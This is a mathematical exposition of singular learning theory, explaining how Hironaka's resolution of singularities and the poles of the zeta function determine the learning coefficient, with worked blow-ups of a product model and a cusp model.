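# Resolution of singularities in singular learning theory

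## What is being calculated, and for which models

Singular learning theory is the branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian models learn when many different parameters give the same probability distribution. Neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models are examples. Textbook large-sample theory assumes that the posterior distribution over parameters approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, but this is false for these models. In the late 1990s, Sumio Watanabe replaced the Gaussian approximation with one based on a theorem from algebraic geometry, Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. The theorem leads to a number λ, the learning coefficient, which determines how fast the model learns.

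### The free energy and its expansion

Suppose that n data points X_1, ..., X_n come independently from a density q(x), the true distribution. A statistician who does not know q proposes a model, meaning a family of densities p(x|w) indexed by a parameter w with d real coordinates, and a prior density φ(w) on a closed and bounded set of parameters. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w lies from the truth:

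K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx

K is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the parameters w for which p(x|w) and q(x) are the same distribution. If such a parameter exists, q is realizable, which is the simplest assumption to start with.

The marginal likelihood is the probability density that model and prior together assign to the data, Z_n = ∫ p(X_1|w) ··· p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, and some of the literature calls it the stochastic complexity. The aim of the whole theory is this expansion for large n:

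F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here S_n = −(1/n) Σ log q(X_i) is the empirical entropy, which depends on the data and the true distribution q but not on the model. The coefficient λ is a positive rational number, the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, and O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. In *Singularities in Learning Theory*, Watanabe (2006) states the stronger result that the remainder converges in distribution.

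Statisticians compare models by their free energies, so λ matters for model selection. It also matters for prediction, because the average error of the Bayesian prediction, measured as the divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution, equals the average increase in F_n − nS_n when one more data point arrives. The λ log n term in that quantity grows by about λ/n from n to n+1. Under an extra condition on the tails of the log likelihood ratio, Watanabe shows that n times the average error tends to λ.

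### Two small models

The two models below each have two parameters, a and b, and describe a single real observation as Gaussian with variance 1. The true distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The divergence between two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by μ is μ²/2, so K is half the square of the model's mean.

The product model has mean ab, which gives K = a²b²/2. It is about the simplest model that resembles a neural network with one hidden unit, in that the incoming weight b has no effect when the outgoing weight a is zero. The zero set of K consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

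The cusp model has mean b² − a³, which gives K = (b² − a³)²/2. The zero set of K is the curve b² = a³, which has no points with negative a. For positive a, the curve has two branches, one above the a-axis and one below. They meet in a sharp point at the origin, where both are tangent to the a-axis.

Neither model is regular. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. They call any other model singular. At a parameter that gives the truth, the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of K's second derivatives. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, instead applies the term to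 the true distribution q, which is regular for the model if K has a single minimum and a positive definite Hessian there. The second usage is more convenient for computing λ, because λ depends on the truth and the prior as well as on the model. For example, if the true mean in the cusp model were 1, the zero set would be the curve b² − a³ = 1, which has no sharp point, and λ would be different.

### The regular case, and where it breaks

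In a regular model the Laplace approximation yields λ. Let L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w) be the average log loss on the data, so that Z_n is the integral of exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w). Expand L_n around its minimum ŵ, the maximum likelihood estimate. The first-order term vanishes, and what remains is

nL_n(w) ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (n/2) (w−ŵ)ᵀ J (w−ŵ)

where J is the Hessian of L_n at ŵ. For large n only a small neighbourhood of ŵ contributes, so the prior can be frozen at φ(ŵ) and the integral becomes a Gaussian one:

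Z_n ≈ exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) · (det J)^(−1/2)

Taking minus the logarithm turns the factor (2π/n)^(d/2) into (d/2) log n plus a constant, while the prior and the determinant contribute only constants. Replacing nL_n(ŵ) by nS_n adds another bounded random term, since a regular model with d parameters can overfit the sample only by a limited amount. So λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. The coefficient is d/2 because the posterior has width of order 1/√n in each of d directions, and each direction contributes one factor n^(−1/2).

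The Gaussian integral step fails in a singular model. If the Hessian of K is not invertible at a true parameter, then in the limit det J is zero there and the formula for Z_n divides by zero. The Gaussian does not decay along directions in which the quadratic form is zero. The true integral is still finite, but its size depends on the higher-order terms that the approximation dropped, or on the length of a curve of minima.

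Sometimes the repair is easy. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post on the theory, treats the case in which K is a sum of squares of only r of the d coordinates. The other coordinates are free parameters and can be discarded, and applying Laplace's method to the rest gives λ = r/2. But λ is not always half the rank of the Hessian. In the product model, the Hessian has rank 1 at a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, but rank 0 at the origin, where every second derivative of a²b²/2 is zero. Half the rank would give λ = 0 there, which would require K to vanish on a whole neighbourhood of the origin, and it does not. The formula also fails for the cusp model at its sharp point.

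### λ as the exponent of a volume

There is a definition of λ that needs no Hessian. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < ε, that is, the volume of the nearly true parameters as the prior measures it. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. In a regular model the region K < ε is close to an ellipsoid whose axes have length proportional to √ε, so its volume goes like ε^(d/2), in agreement with Laplace. For K = w⁴ in one dimension the region is |w| < ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. The connection with the free energy is that exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it. The integral of exp(−nK) against the prior is therefore of the same order as V(1/n), and minus the logarithm of V(1/n) is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant.

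For the two small models the volume can be found by hand. Give a and b independent uniform priors on the interval from −1 to 1. In the product model, K < ε means |ab| < δ with δ = √(2ε), and an elementary integral gives

V(ε) = δ (1 + log(1/δ))

To leading order, the area is proportional to √ε log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing of the axes at the origin. Away from the origin, the region around each axis is a thin strip whose width is proportional to √ε and inversely proportional to the distance from the origin. Integrating this width along the axis gives the logarithm.

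In the cusp model the condition is |b² − a³| < δ, again with δ = √(2ε). Substituting a = δ^(1/3) s and b = δ^(1/2) t turns the condition into |t² − s³| < 1 and multiplies the area element by δ^(1/3 + 1/2) = δ^(5/6). The region |t² − s³| < 1 extends to infinity along two tails, but their width falls like s^(−3/2), so the total area is finite. Hence V(ε) is proportional to ε^(5/12), and λ = 5/12 with m = 1. Along the smooth part of the curve alone, the exponent would be 1/2. The smallest exponent always determines λ, and it occurs here at the cusp, which has a larger volume of nearly true parameters around it than the rest of the curve.

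The Laplace approximation would assign λ = 1 to both models. At n = 1,000 that gives a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.9 for the cusp and 1.5 for the product. For the product, the log log term cancels more than half of the (1/2) log n term. The bounded remainder can be of similar size at this n, so these figures show the trend rather than the free energy itself.

The volume V(ε) can also be used to show that λ is at most d/2 when the prior is positive at a true parameter w_0 in the interior of its support. Near w_0 the divergence is at most a constant times |w − w_0|², so the region K < ε contains a ball of radius proportional to √ε, and V(ε) is at least of order ε^(d/2). This argument requires the prior to be positive at w_0. In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe considers Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant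 of the Fisher information matrix and so vanishes at the singular parameters. With that prior λ is at least d/2, and the singularities no longer improve prediction.

### Why K has to be analytic

V(ε) need not follow a power law. A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. It is real analytic if, near every point, it also equals its Taylor series at that point, which is a much stronger condition. The standard example of a function that is smooth but not real analytic is exp(−1/w²), with the value 0 at w = 0. All its derivatives at 0 are zero, so its Taylor series there is identically zero, yet the function is positive everywhere else.

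This can happen to a divergence. If the true mean is 0, a Gaussian model with variance 1 and mean √2 · exp(−1/(2w²)) has K(w) = exp(−1/w²). The region K < ε is then |w| < (log(1/ε))^(−1/2), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. No λ > 0 exists, and the free energy exceeds nS_n only by a term of order log log n. An analytic function cannot be this flat at a point unless it is zero throughout a neighbourhood. In one variable it is always a power w^k times a factor that does not vanish, and the exponent k gives λ directly. In several variables an analytic function need not be a product of powers of the original coordinates, as (b² − a³)² shows, but Hironaka's theorem gives coordinates in which it is.

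### Where the method came from

Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964. Its use for integrals goes back to a question Israel Gel'fand asked at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954. For a polynomial f and a complex number s, he asked whether the integral of |f(x)|^s against a smooth function extends to a meromorphic function of s (one whose only singularities are poles) on the whole complex plane. *Introduction to the monodromy conjecture* (Veys, 2024) recounts how Joseph Bernstein with Sergei Gel'fand, and also Michael Atiyah, used resolution of the singularities of f to prove around 1970 that it does. Bernstein found a second proof based on an identity between differential operators. Watanabe took f to be the divergence K. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), he derived the law for the free energy with an identity of Bernstein's kind and used resolution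 to calculate the two constants. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, his conference paper of the same year, works out a regression model with two hyperbolic-tangent units and four parameters whose true function is zero, and finds λ = 2/3, where a regular model would have 2. The monograph *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) assembled the theory and remains the standard reference.

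### The order of the work

A calculation of λ for a new model usually runs as follows.

1. Check the conditions. The log likelihood ratio log(q(x)/p(x|w)) must be analytic in w, the prior must behave well on the zero set of K, and q should be realizable. If it is not, a condition on the variance of the log likelihood ratio has to take the place of realizability.
2. Simplify K. Any function that stays between two positive multiples of K has the same λ and m. In the two small models this only removes the factor 1/2, but in the hyperbolic-tangent example it let Watanabe replace an integral by the polynomial (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)². The step is worth some effort, because Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe explicit resolution as generally impractical.
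3. Resolve what is left: change coordinates until the function is a product of powers, and keep track of the Jacobian determinant of the change.
4. Read λ and m from the exponents of the function and of the Jacobian.
5. Test the answer. It has to satisfy 0 < λ ≤ d/2 if the prior is positive, and 1 ≤ m ≤ d. One can also draw parameters from the prior, estimate V(ε), and plot log V(ε) against log ε, whose slope tends to λ. When m is greater than 1 the slope converges slowly. In the product model it is still 0.43 at ε = 10⁻⁶, which is nearer to the cusp's 5/12 than to the correct 1/2.

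## Hironaka's theorem: changing coordinates until the divergence is a product of powers

No ordinary change of coordinates turns the cusp function (b² − a³)² into a product of powers. In the plane, the zero set of a product of powers consists of coordinate axes, and a smooth invertible map cannot straighten a sharp point into an axis. Hironaka's theorem allows the map g to be non-invertible on the zero set, where it may collapse a whole curve to a single point. This freedom lets the theorem hold for every analytic function that is not identically zero.

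### The statement

Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives the theorem in the form that learning theory uses. Let K be real analytic near a point w_0 of R^d, with K(w_0) = 0, and suppose that K is not zero on a whole neighbourhood of w_0. Then there are an open set W containing w_0, a d-dimensional real analytic manifold U (a space that looks like a piece of R^d near each of its points) and a real analytic map g from U to W such that:

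1. The map g is proper, which means that the preimage of every compact set is compact. In R^d the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones.
2. Let W_0 be the zero set of K in W, and U_0 its preimage in U. Then g is an analytic isomorphism from U without U_0 to W without W_0. It pairs off the points of the two sets, and its inverse is analytic too.
3. Around every point of U_0 there are local coordinates u_1, ..., u_d, with the point itself at u = 0, in which

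K(g(u)) = A(u) · u_1^(2k_1) ··· u_d^(2k_d)

det g′(u) = B(u) · u_1^(h_1) ··· u_d^(h_d)

The numbers k_j and h_j are non-negative integers, and A and B are analytic functions that are not zero at u = 0.

For a general analytic function, the exponents in the first formula can be odd. A divergence is never negative, so its exponents are even and A is positive. Watanabe omits A from the formula. This is valid because, if k_1 > 0, we can absorb A by taking u_1 · A(u)^(1/(2k_1)) as the new first coordinate, which changes the Jacobian determinant only by a nonzero factor.

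The product model's divergence, a²b²/2, already has the required form, so g can be the identity map. The exponents of a and b are both 2 in K and both 0 in the Jacobian, and A = 1/2.

### What each clause is for

The marginal likelihood and the volume V(ε) are integrals over the parameters, so g must leave integrals unchanged. Clause 2 ensures this. The zero set of an analytic function that is not identically zero has volume zero, and U_0 has volume zero as well, since in each chart it is a union of coordinate hyperplanes. Both sets can be ignored, and on what remains the usual change of variables applies:

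∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ exp(−nK(g(u))) φ(g(u)) |det g′(u)| du

The left side is an integral over W, and the right side is an integral over U. In effect, the model is the same but written in new coordinates, with φ(g(u)) |det g′(u)| as the prior.

Properness rules out the trivial choice in which U is W with the zero set removed and g is the inclusion. This choice satisfies clause 2, and it satisfies clause 3 because U_0 is empty. But we would learn nothing from it about the parameters near W_0, which are the ones that matter for large n. Abramovich (2017), in *Resolution of singularities of complex algebraic varieties and their families*, makes the same point about deleting the singular points of a variety. The inclusion is not proper because the preimage of a closed ball around w_0 is the ball with the zero set removed, which is not closed in R^d.

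Properness also keeps the number of charts finite. Finitely many open sets W cover a compact parameter set, and the preimage of each compact piece is compact, so finitely many coordinate patches cover it. Watanabe writes the integral over U as a finite sum of integrals over unit cubes [0,1]^d. With infinitely many charts, there might be no smallest exponent.

Clause 3 has to cover the Jacobian because the Jacobian multiplies the prior in the integral. When K and the Jacobian are both products of powers, the leading part of the integral in each chart splits into one-dimensional integrals, whose exponents give λ. Watanabe's version includes the prior φ in the second formula. If φ is positive on the zero set, it can be absorbed into the factor B. If φ is analytic but vanishes at some true parameters, one can apply the theorem to K·φ. Convergent power series factor uniquely, so if K·φ is a product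 of powers times a non-zero function, K and φ each have that form too.

### Blowing up a point

The map g is a chain of simple maps called blow-ups. Abramovich describes the blow-up of the plane at the origin as the set of pairs consisting of a point and a line through the origin that contains it. A point other than the origin lies on exactly one such line, so nothing changes there. The origin lies on all of them, so it is replaced by a curve, called the exceptional curve, with one point for each such line.

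Coordinates make this concrete. A line of slope t consists of the points (s, st), so put

a = s, b = st

These coordinates reach every line except the vertical one. A second chart, a = xy and b = y, covers the vertical line, and its coordinate x is the reciprocal of the slope. In the first chart

a² + b² = s² + s²t² = s²(1 + t²)

The matrix of partial derivatives has rows (1, 0) and (t, s), and its determinant is s. The factor 1 + t² is never zero for real t, so the function is in normal crossing form. Along the exceptional curve s = 0, the exponent is 2 in the function and 1 in the Jacobian. In the second chart the function is y²(x² + 1) and the Jacobian is y. The exponents are the same in both charts because s = 0 and y = 0 describe the same curve.

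Polar coordinates similarly turn a² + b² into r² with Jacobian r, and t is the tangent of the angle. Unlike polar coordinates, the blow-up uses only polynomial formulas, so another blow-up can be applied directly to the result. Up to the factor 1/2, a² + b² is the divergence of a regular two-parameter model. It is not a product of powers of a and b, so even a regular model needs one blow-up before its divergence has the form given in the theorem.

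In d dimensions, the centre of a blow-up, the set that gets replaced, can be any smooth set. If the centre is given by x_1 = ... = x_r = 0, the blow-up has r charts. In the i-th chart, x_i and x_(r+1), ..., x_d are unchanged, and each of the other r − 1 coordinates becomes x_j = x_i y_j. The Jacobian of this substitution is x_i^(r−1), up to sign. A function that vanishes to order μ along the centre gains the factor x_i^μ.

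The centre often has to be larger than a point. Kurumadani treats a mixture of two binomial distributions, each with two trials, with success probabilities 1/2 + θ_1 and 1/2 + θ_2 and weights 1/2 − τ and 1/2 + τ respectively. The truth is a single binomial with two trials and probability 1/2. The model equals the truth whenever θ_1 = θ_2 = 0, whatever τ is, so the zero set contains a line. Blow-ups centred only at the origin cannot produce normal crossings, because the same difficulty remains at other points of the line arbitrarily close to the origin. Kurumadani therefore blows up along the line and treats τ as a constant. After a linear substitution, the leading terms of K are a multiple of θ_1² plus a multiple of θ_2⁴, and two blow-ups are enough to produce normal crossings.

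### The cusp in three blow-ups

Let f = b² − a³. Then the cusp model has K = f²/2, and resolving f is enough because squaring only doubles its exponents.

The first blow-up has its centre at the origin. With a = s and b = st,

f = s²t² − s³ = s²(t² − s), Jacobian s

The new curve, E₁, has equation s = 0. The original curve is now the parabola s = t², which is smooth, but f is not yet in product form. The parabola is tangent to E₁ at s = t = 0, so s and t² − s cannot both serve as coordinates there. In the other chart, f = y²(1 − x³y), and the factor in brackets equals 1 on the exceptional curve, so that chart needs no further work.

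The second blow-up has its centre at the point of tangency, s = t = 0. With s = pt,

f = p²t²(t² − pt) = p²t³(t − p), Jacobian pt²

The Jacobians of successive blow-ups multiply. The first Jacobian, s, becomes pt in the new coordinates, and the second blow-up contributes another factor of t, so the total is pt². The new curve E₂ is t = 0, E₁ is now p = 0, and the original curve is the line t = p. All three lines pass through the origin of the chart, but only two of them can be coordinate axes. The other chart, with t = sx, gives f = s³(sx² − 1) and Jacobian s², and needs no further blow-up.

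The third blow-up has its centre at the triple point p = t = 0. With p = u and t = uq,

f = u² · u³q³ · (uq − u) = u⁶q³(q − 1), Jacobian u⁴q²

The third new curve, E₃, is u = 0. It meets E₂ at q = 0 and the original curve at q = 1, so at most two curves pass through any point. Near q = 1, we can use q − 1 as a coordinate, and q³ is a non-zero factor. The remaining chart, p = vr and t = v, gives f = v⁶r²(1 − r) with Jacobian v⁴r. It contains the crossing of E₃ with E₁, at r = 0.

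| Curve | Exponent in f | Exponent in K | Exponent in the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| E₂ | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| E₃ | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Original curve | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The three substitutions in the last chart combine into a = u²q and b = u³q², so a reader can check the result without the intermediate steps. Substituting these into b² − a³ gives u⁶q⁴ − u⁶q³, and the determinant of the partial derivatives is 4u⁴q² − 3u⁴q² = u⁴q². The curve E₃ determines the learning coefficient, since (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12, which matches the volume calculation.

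Abramovich resolves the same cusp and counts four blow-ups, the fourth along the original curve q = 1. Blowing up along a set defined by a single equation changes nothing, but the general procedure includes this step because it stops only when exceptional curves make up the whole zero set.

### Why the process ends

Nothing so far guarantees that a sequence of blow-ups ends. The proof measures progress by the order of f at a point, which is the degree of the lowest nonzero term in its Taylor series there. If the largest order is m, blowing up a smooth centre made up of points of order m produces a factor of (exceptional coordinate)^m, and the remaining factor has order at most m everywhere. Its largest order can stay at m, however. For f = b² − a⁵, the first blow-up gives s²(t² − s³), whose remaining factor t² − s³ still has order 2 at the origin. A second blow-up lowers the order to 1.

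To show that the order must fall eventually, one looks for the points of order m on a smaller space. Kollár (2008), in *Resolution of Singularities*, explains the idea on a polynomial in one variable y whose coefficients are functions of the other variables x:

f = y^m + c_2(x) y^(m−2) + ... + c_m(x)

In suitable coordinates, every analytic function of order m has this form, up to a non-zero factor. The term in y^(m−1) is missing because a shift of y removes it, as in completing the square. Differentiating m − 1 times with respect to y therefore gives m!·y. Every derivative of order m − 1 vanishes at a point of order m, so all such points lie on the hypersurface y = 0. After a blow-up at such a point, the remaining factor has the same form, so the conclusion still holds. Such a hypersurface is said to have maximal contact. The definition in *Resolution except for minimal singularities I*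 (2011) requires the hypersurface to keep containing the points of maximal order after any permitted sequence of blow-ups.

A point on y = 0 has order m exactly when each coefficient c_i vanishes there to order at least i. The coefficients depend on one variable fewer than f does, so the proof can use induction on the dimension. A blow-up divides c_i by the i-th power of the exceptional coordinate. For b² − a⁵, the only coefficient is −a⁵, which has to vanish to order at least 2. Successive blow-ups lower its exponent from 5 to 3 to 1, and at 1 the order of f drops. For the cusp, one blow-up lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. With more variables, the coefficients are singular functions, and the induction must keep track of the thresholds i and the exceptional surfaces from earlier steps.

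The centres must be chosen carefully, because blowing up the worst point each time can fail. For example, the surface x² = y²z is singular along the whole z-axis and looks worst at the origin. Blowing up the origin by putting x = x_1z and y = y_1z gives x_1² = y_1²z, the same surface again. Blowing up the entire singular line works at once, since x = x_1y leaves the smooth surface x_1² = z. Kollár also gives an example in four variables showing that no rule can succeed if it blows up one smooth centre at a time and depends only on the current singularities. The procedure must also record the earlier exceptional surfaces.

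The argument requires m to be invertible, so that it can shift y, and m! to be non-zero. Both conditions hold in characteristic zero, which includes the real and complex numbers, but fail in characteristic p, where p ones add up to zero, whenever p divides m. Abramovich (2025), in *Resolution of singularities for the dynamical mathematician*, cites R. Narasimhan's example in characteristic 2 that has no hypersurface of maximal contact. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, notes that the usual measures of progress can stall or temporarily rise in positive characteristic. An anonymous author has now proved resolution in positive and mixed characteristic, and Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, posted the proof on 6 December. It is about 4.5 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it compiled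 on their machine. Learning theory needs only characteristic zero, because its parameters are real numbers.

### Later proofs, and the step to analytic functions

Hironaka's proof tracked the Hilbert–Samuel function, a more detailed invariant than the order, and was famously hard. Abramovich quotes Alexander Grothendieck admitting that he had not worked through all of it. Later authors made the construction explicit. In 1997 Edward Bierstone and Pierre Milman defined an invariant at each point whose largest values mark the next centre. Abramovich shows that the end of such a proof is short, because the invariant decreases at every step and takes values in a well-ordered set, where no sequence can decrease for ever.

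A hypersurface of maximal contact is never unique, and different choices could lead to local resolutions that do not fit together. In 2005, Jarosław Włodarczyk solved this problem by replacing the function with a larger system of functions for which all the choices are equivalent. Kollár builds on this and does not need a special invariant. According to Kollár, the proof became simpler as people stopped trying to control the process so tightly.

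More recent work uses weighted blow-ups, in which the coordinates scale at different rates. *Resolution Except for the Normal-Crossing Locus and Galois actions* (Włodarczyk, 2026) uses them to construct a canonical algorithm in characteristic zero. On the cusp, substituting a = r²x and b = r³ gives f = r⁶(1 − x³) and a Jacobian of 3r⁴ up to sign. This single substitution produces E₃, with its exponents 12 and 4, without producing E₁ or E₂. The weights 2 and 3 match the scaling by δ^(1/3) and δ^(1/2) in the volume calculation. However, the new space is more complicated. In the chart a = r², b = r³y, the points (r, y) and (−r, −y) give the same parameters, so the space is locally a manifold divided by a symmetry, and is called a stack.

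Hironaka's best-known result concerns algebraic varieties, the zero sets of polynomials, whereas a divergence is usually an infinite power series. Modern proofs extend to this case with little extra work. Kollár constructs a resolution that is compatible with restriction to open subsets, and more generally with all smooth maps. The resolution near a point depends only on the power series there, so resolutions of small pieces agree where the pieces overlap, and the theorem extends to analytic spaces. Since the construction works over any field of characteristic zero, the blow-up centres for a function with real coefficients are defined by real equations.

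### Many resolutions, one λ

The theorem guarantees that g exists, but the algorithm behind it is impractical because its systems of functions grow so fast. For a function of order m in n variables, Kollár estimates that the first step replaces it with a system of more than e^(mn) functions, each of order at least e^m, and each later reduction in dimension may bring another exponential increase. People calculating by hand therefore rely on the model's special structure to choose centres.

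Watanabe also notes that every K has infinitely many resolutions, and blowing up one more point always gives another. Some are more complicated than necessary. Kollár shows that for the surface x² + y³ = z⁶, the general method produces eight exceptional curves, where one is enough. Surfaces always have a smallest resolution, but in higher dimensions one need not exist.

The manifold U, the number of charts and the list of exponents depend on which resolution we choose, but the learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m are the same for every resolution. This is because λ and m describe how fast the volume V(ε) shrinks, and the definition of V(ε) involves only K and the prior.

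Unnecessary blow-ups lengthen the list of exponents but never lower the minimum ratio. For example, suppose we blow up the point on the cusp where E₃ meets the original curve. The new curve has exponent 12 + 2 = 14 in K and 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 in the Jacobian, where the extra 1 comes from the new blow-up. Its ratio is therefore (5 + 1)/14 = 3/7, which lies between the 5/12 of E₃ and the 1/2 of the original curve. At every crossing of two curves, the new ratio lies between the old two, because its numerator is the sum of their numerators and its denominator the sum of their denominators. Blowing up a point on only one curve gives a higher ratio than that curve's.

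## From the product form to the learning coefficient: the poles of the zeta function

The ratio (h + 1)/(2k), which picked out the curve E₃ on the cusp, comes from an integral. For a complex number z, let

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

where w runs over the parameter set. This is the zeta function of the learning problem. It converges whenever z has a positive real part, because |K^z| is then a positive power of K, and K has a finite maximum on a closed and bounded set. At z = 0 its value is 1, the total prior probability. For negative z the integrand is infinite on the zero set of K, but the integral still converges until z reaches −λ. So λ is a limit on the powers of 1/K that the prior can integrate.

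Getting from there to the marginal likelihood requires values of ζ beyond −λ, where the integral diverges. An analytic function has at most one analytic extension, called its analytic continuation, to a larger connected region. The continuation of ζ is defined on the whole complex plane except for isolated poles. A function has a pole of order r at z_0 if it grows like 1/(z − z_0)^r near z_0.

### One coordinate

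*The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* has the simplest example, K = θ² with a uniform prior on [0, 1]:

ζ(z) = ∫ θ^(2z) dθ = 1/(2z + 1)

The integral converges only if the real part of z is greater than −1/2. The fraction is defined for every z except −1/2, so it is the integral's meromorphic continuation, with a single pole of order 1 at z = −1/2. Here λ = 1/2, the value for a regular model with one parameter.

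After a resolution, each coordinate contributes an integral of the form

∫ u^(2kz+h) ψ(u) du, with u from 0 to 1

where ψ is smooth. Veys continues such an integral by splitting off the value of ψ at 0. Write ψ(u) = ψ(0) + u·r(u), where r is smooth too. The first term integrates to ψ(0)/(2kz + h + 1). The second has an extra power of u, so its integral converges further to the left, as far as −(h + 2)/(2k). Splitting r in the same way moves the boundary left by another 1/(2k), and so on without end. The only possible poles are therefore

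z = −(h + 1 + l)/(2k), l = 0, 1, 2, ...

The pole with l = 0 is always there if ψ(0) is not zero.

### All coordinates and all charts

For a general K, the resolution map g gives

ζ(z) = ∫ K(g(u))^z φ(g(u)) |det g′(u)| du

Since g is proper, finitely many charts cover the region of integration. To divide the integral among them, one uses a partition of unity: smooth non-negative functions that add up to 1 everywhere, each of them zero outside a single chart. The piece of ζ in one chart is then

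∫ |u_1|^(2k_1 z + h_1) ··· |u_d|^(2k_d z + h_d) A(u)^z ψ(u) du

where ψ collects the prior, the function from the partition and the nonvanishing factor of the Jacobian. The factor A is positive, so A^z is smooth in u and has no poles in z. Applying the one-variable step to each coordinate in turn produces a leading term proportional to the product of the fractions 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1). Hence

λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all charts and coordinates with k_j > 0

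m = the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum at one point

The condition "at one point" matters because the order of a pole rises only when several factors of the same product have a pole at the same z. If two surfaces have the same ratio but never meet, each contributes a separate term with a pole of order 1 at the same z, and the sum of those terms still has a pole of order 1.

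All the poles are negative rational numbers, since h_j and l are non-negative integers and k_j is a positive integer. The pieces from different charts cannot cancel at the largest pole. For real z slightly greater than −λ, every piece is positive, so the parts that tend to infinity add up.

As a first check, blowing up the true parameter of a regular model gives an exponent of 2 in K and d − 1 in the Jacobian, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. *Expectations and the Exceptional Divisor* (Gerraty and Murfet, 2025) includes the example K = a⁴b², which needs no blow-up. The ratios are 1/4 for a and 1/2 for b, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

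The minimum is taken over the whole zero set, and finding where it occurs can be difficult. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, stated a conjecture which would imply that the minimum always occurs where K vanishes to the highest order. That consequence is false in general. For example, if there are three parameters and K = (x² + y² + z²)²(x − 1)², then K vanishes to order 4 at the origin, where the ratio is 3/4, but only to order 2 on the plane x = 1, where the ratio is 1/2.

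Conventions also differ between authors. Lin writes K^(−z), which makes the poles positive and λ the smallest of them. For a sum of squares f_1² + ... + f_r², Lin uses the exponent −z/2, which doubles the result. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) follows the same convention and halves the threshold to obtain the learning coefficient. The cusp function b² − a³ has threshold 5/6, and its square has threshold 5/12.

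### Candidates and actual poles

Below the largest pole, a resolution gives only candidate poles. In the last section, an unnecessary fourth blow-up on the cusp produced a curve with ratio 3/7. But ζ has no pole at −3/7, because its definition does not involve the resolution and the first three blow-ups do not give −3/7 as a candidate. For complex functions, Grulha (2026) proves in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* that the expansion of the volume V(ε) determines the actual poles, with their orders and coefficients.

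Resolution is one of two known ways to continue ζ. It reduces the problem to products of powers, which Israel Gel'fand and Georgii Shilov had already dealt with, as *Bernstein-Sato polynomials in commutative algebra* (2021) recounts. Bernstein's second proof uses a polynomial b(z) instead. According to *Survey on the D-module f^s* (2015), Mikio Sato introduced this polynomial to answer Gel'fand's question, and Bernstein proved that it exists in general. It satisfies an identity

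D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z

where D is a differential operator in w whose coefficients may depend on z. For K = w², differentiating twice is enough:

(d²/dw²) w^(2z+2) = (2z + 2)(2z + 1) w^(2z)

If the prior φ is smooth and vanishes near the ends of its interval, integrating by parts twice gives

ζ(z) = 1/((2z + 1)(2z + 2)) · ∫ |w|^(2z+2) φ″(w) dw

The integral on the right converges when Re(z) > −3/2, so one step has moved the boundary left by 1. Repeating the step extends the zeta function to the whole complex plane. The candidate poles are the roots of b and those roots minus positive integers. Here −1/2 is a pole if φ(0) > 0, but −1 is not a pole because the integral of φ″ is zero.

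*On a Bernstein-Sato polynomial of a meromorphic function* (2021) credits Masaki Kashiwara with proving that all roots of b are negative rationals. This gives a second reason why the poles of ζ are rational. But b is less useful for finding λ, because its largest root can come from non-real points of the zero set.

### From poles to the marginal likelihood

Let V(t) again be the prior probability that K(w) < t. Its derivative v(t) is the density of states, a name from physics, where K would be an energy. The other function we need is

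Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

Apart from the factor exp(−nS_n), this is the marginal likelihood with the fluctuations of real data left out. Grouping the parameters by their value of K reduces both integrals to one dimension:

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt

ζ is a Mellin transform of v, and Z(n) is its Laplace transform. One can therefore find v from the poles of ζ and then Z(n) from v. Only small t matters, because the parameters with K ≥ ε contribute at most exp(−nε) to Z(n) and no poles to ζ.

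A direct calculation gives, for t from 0 to 1,

∫ t^z · t^(λ−1) (log(1/t))^(m−1) dt = (m − 1)!/(z + λ)^m

Suppose that ζ behaves like C/(z + λ)^m near its largest pole. Then the matching term in the density of states is

v(t) ≈ C/(m − 1)! · t^(λ−1) (log(1/t))^(m−1)

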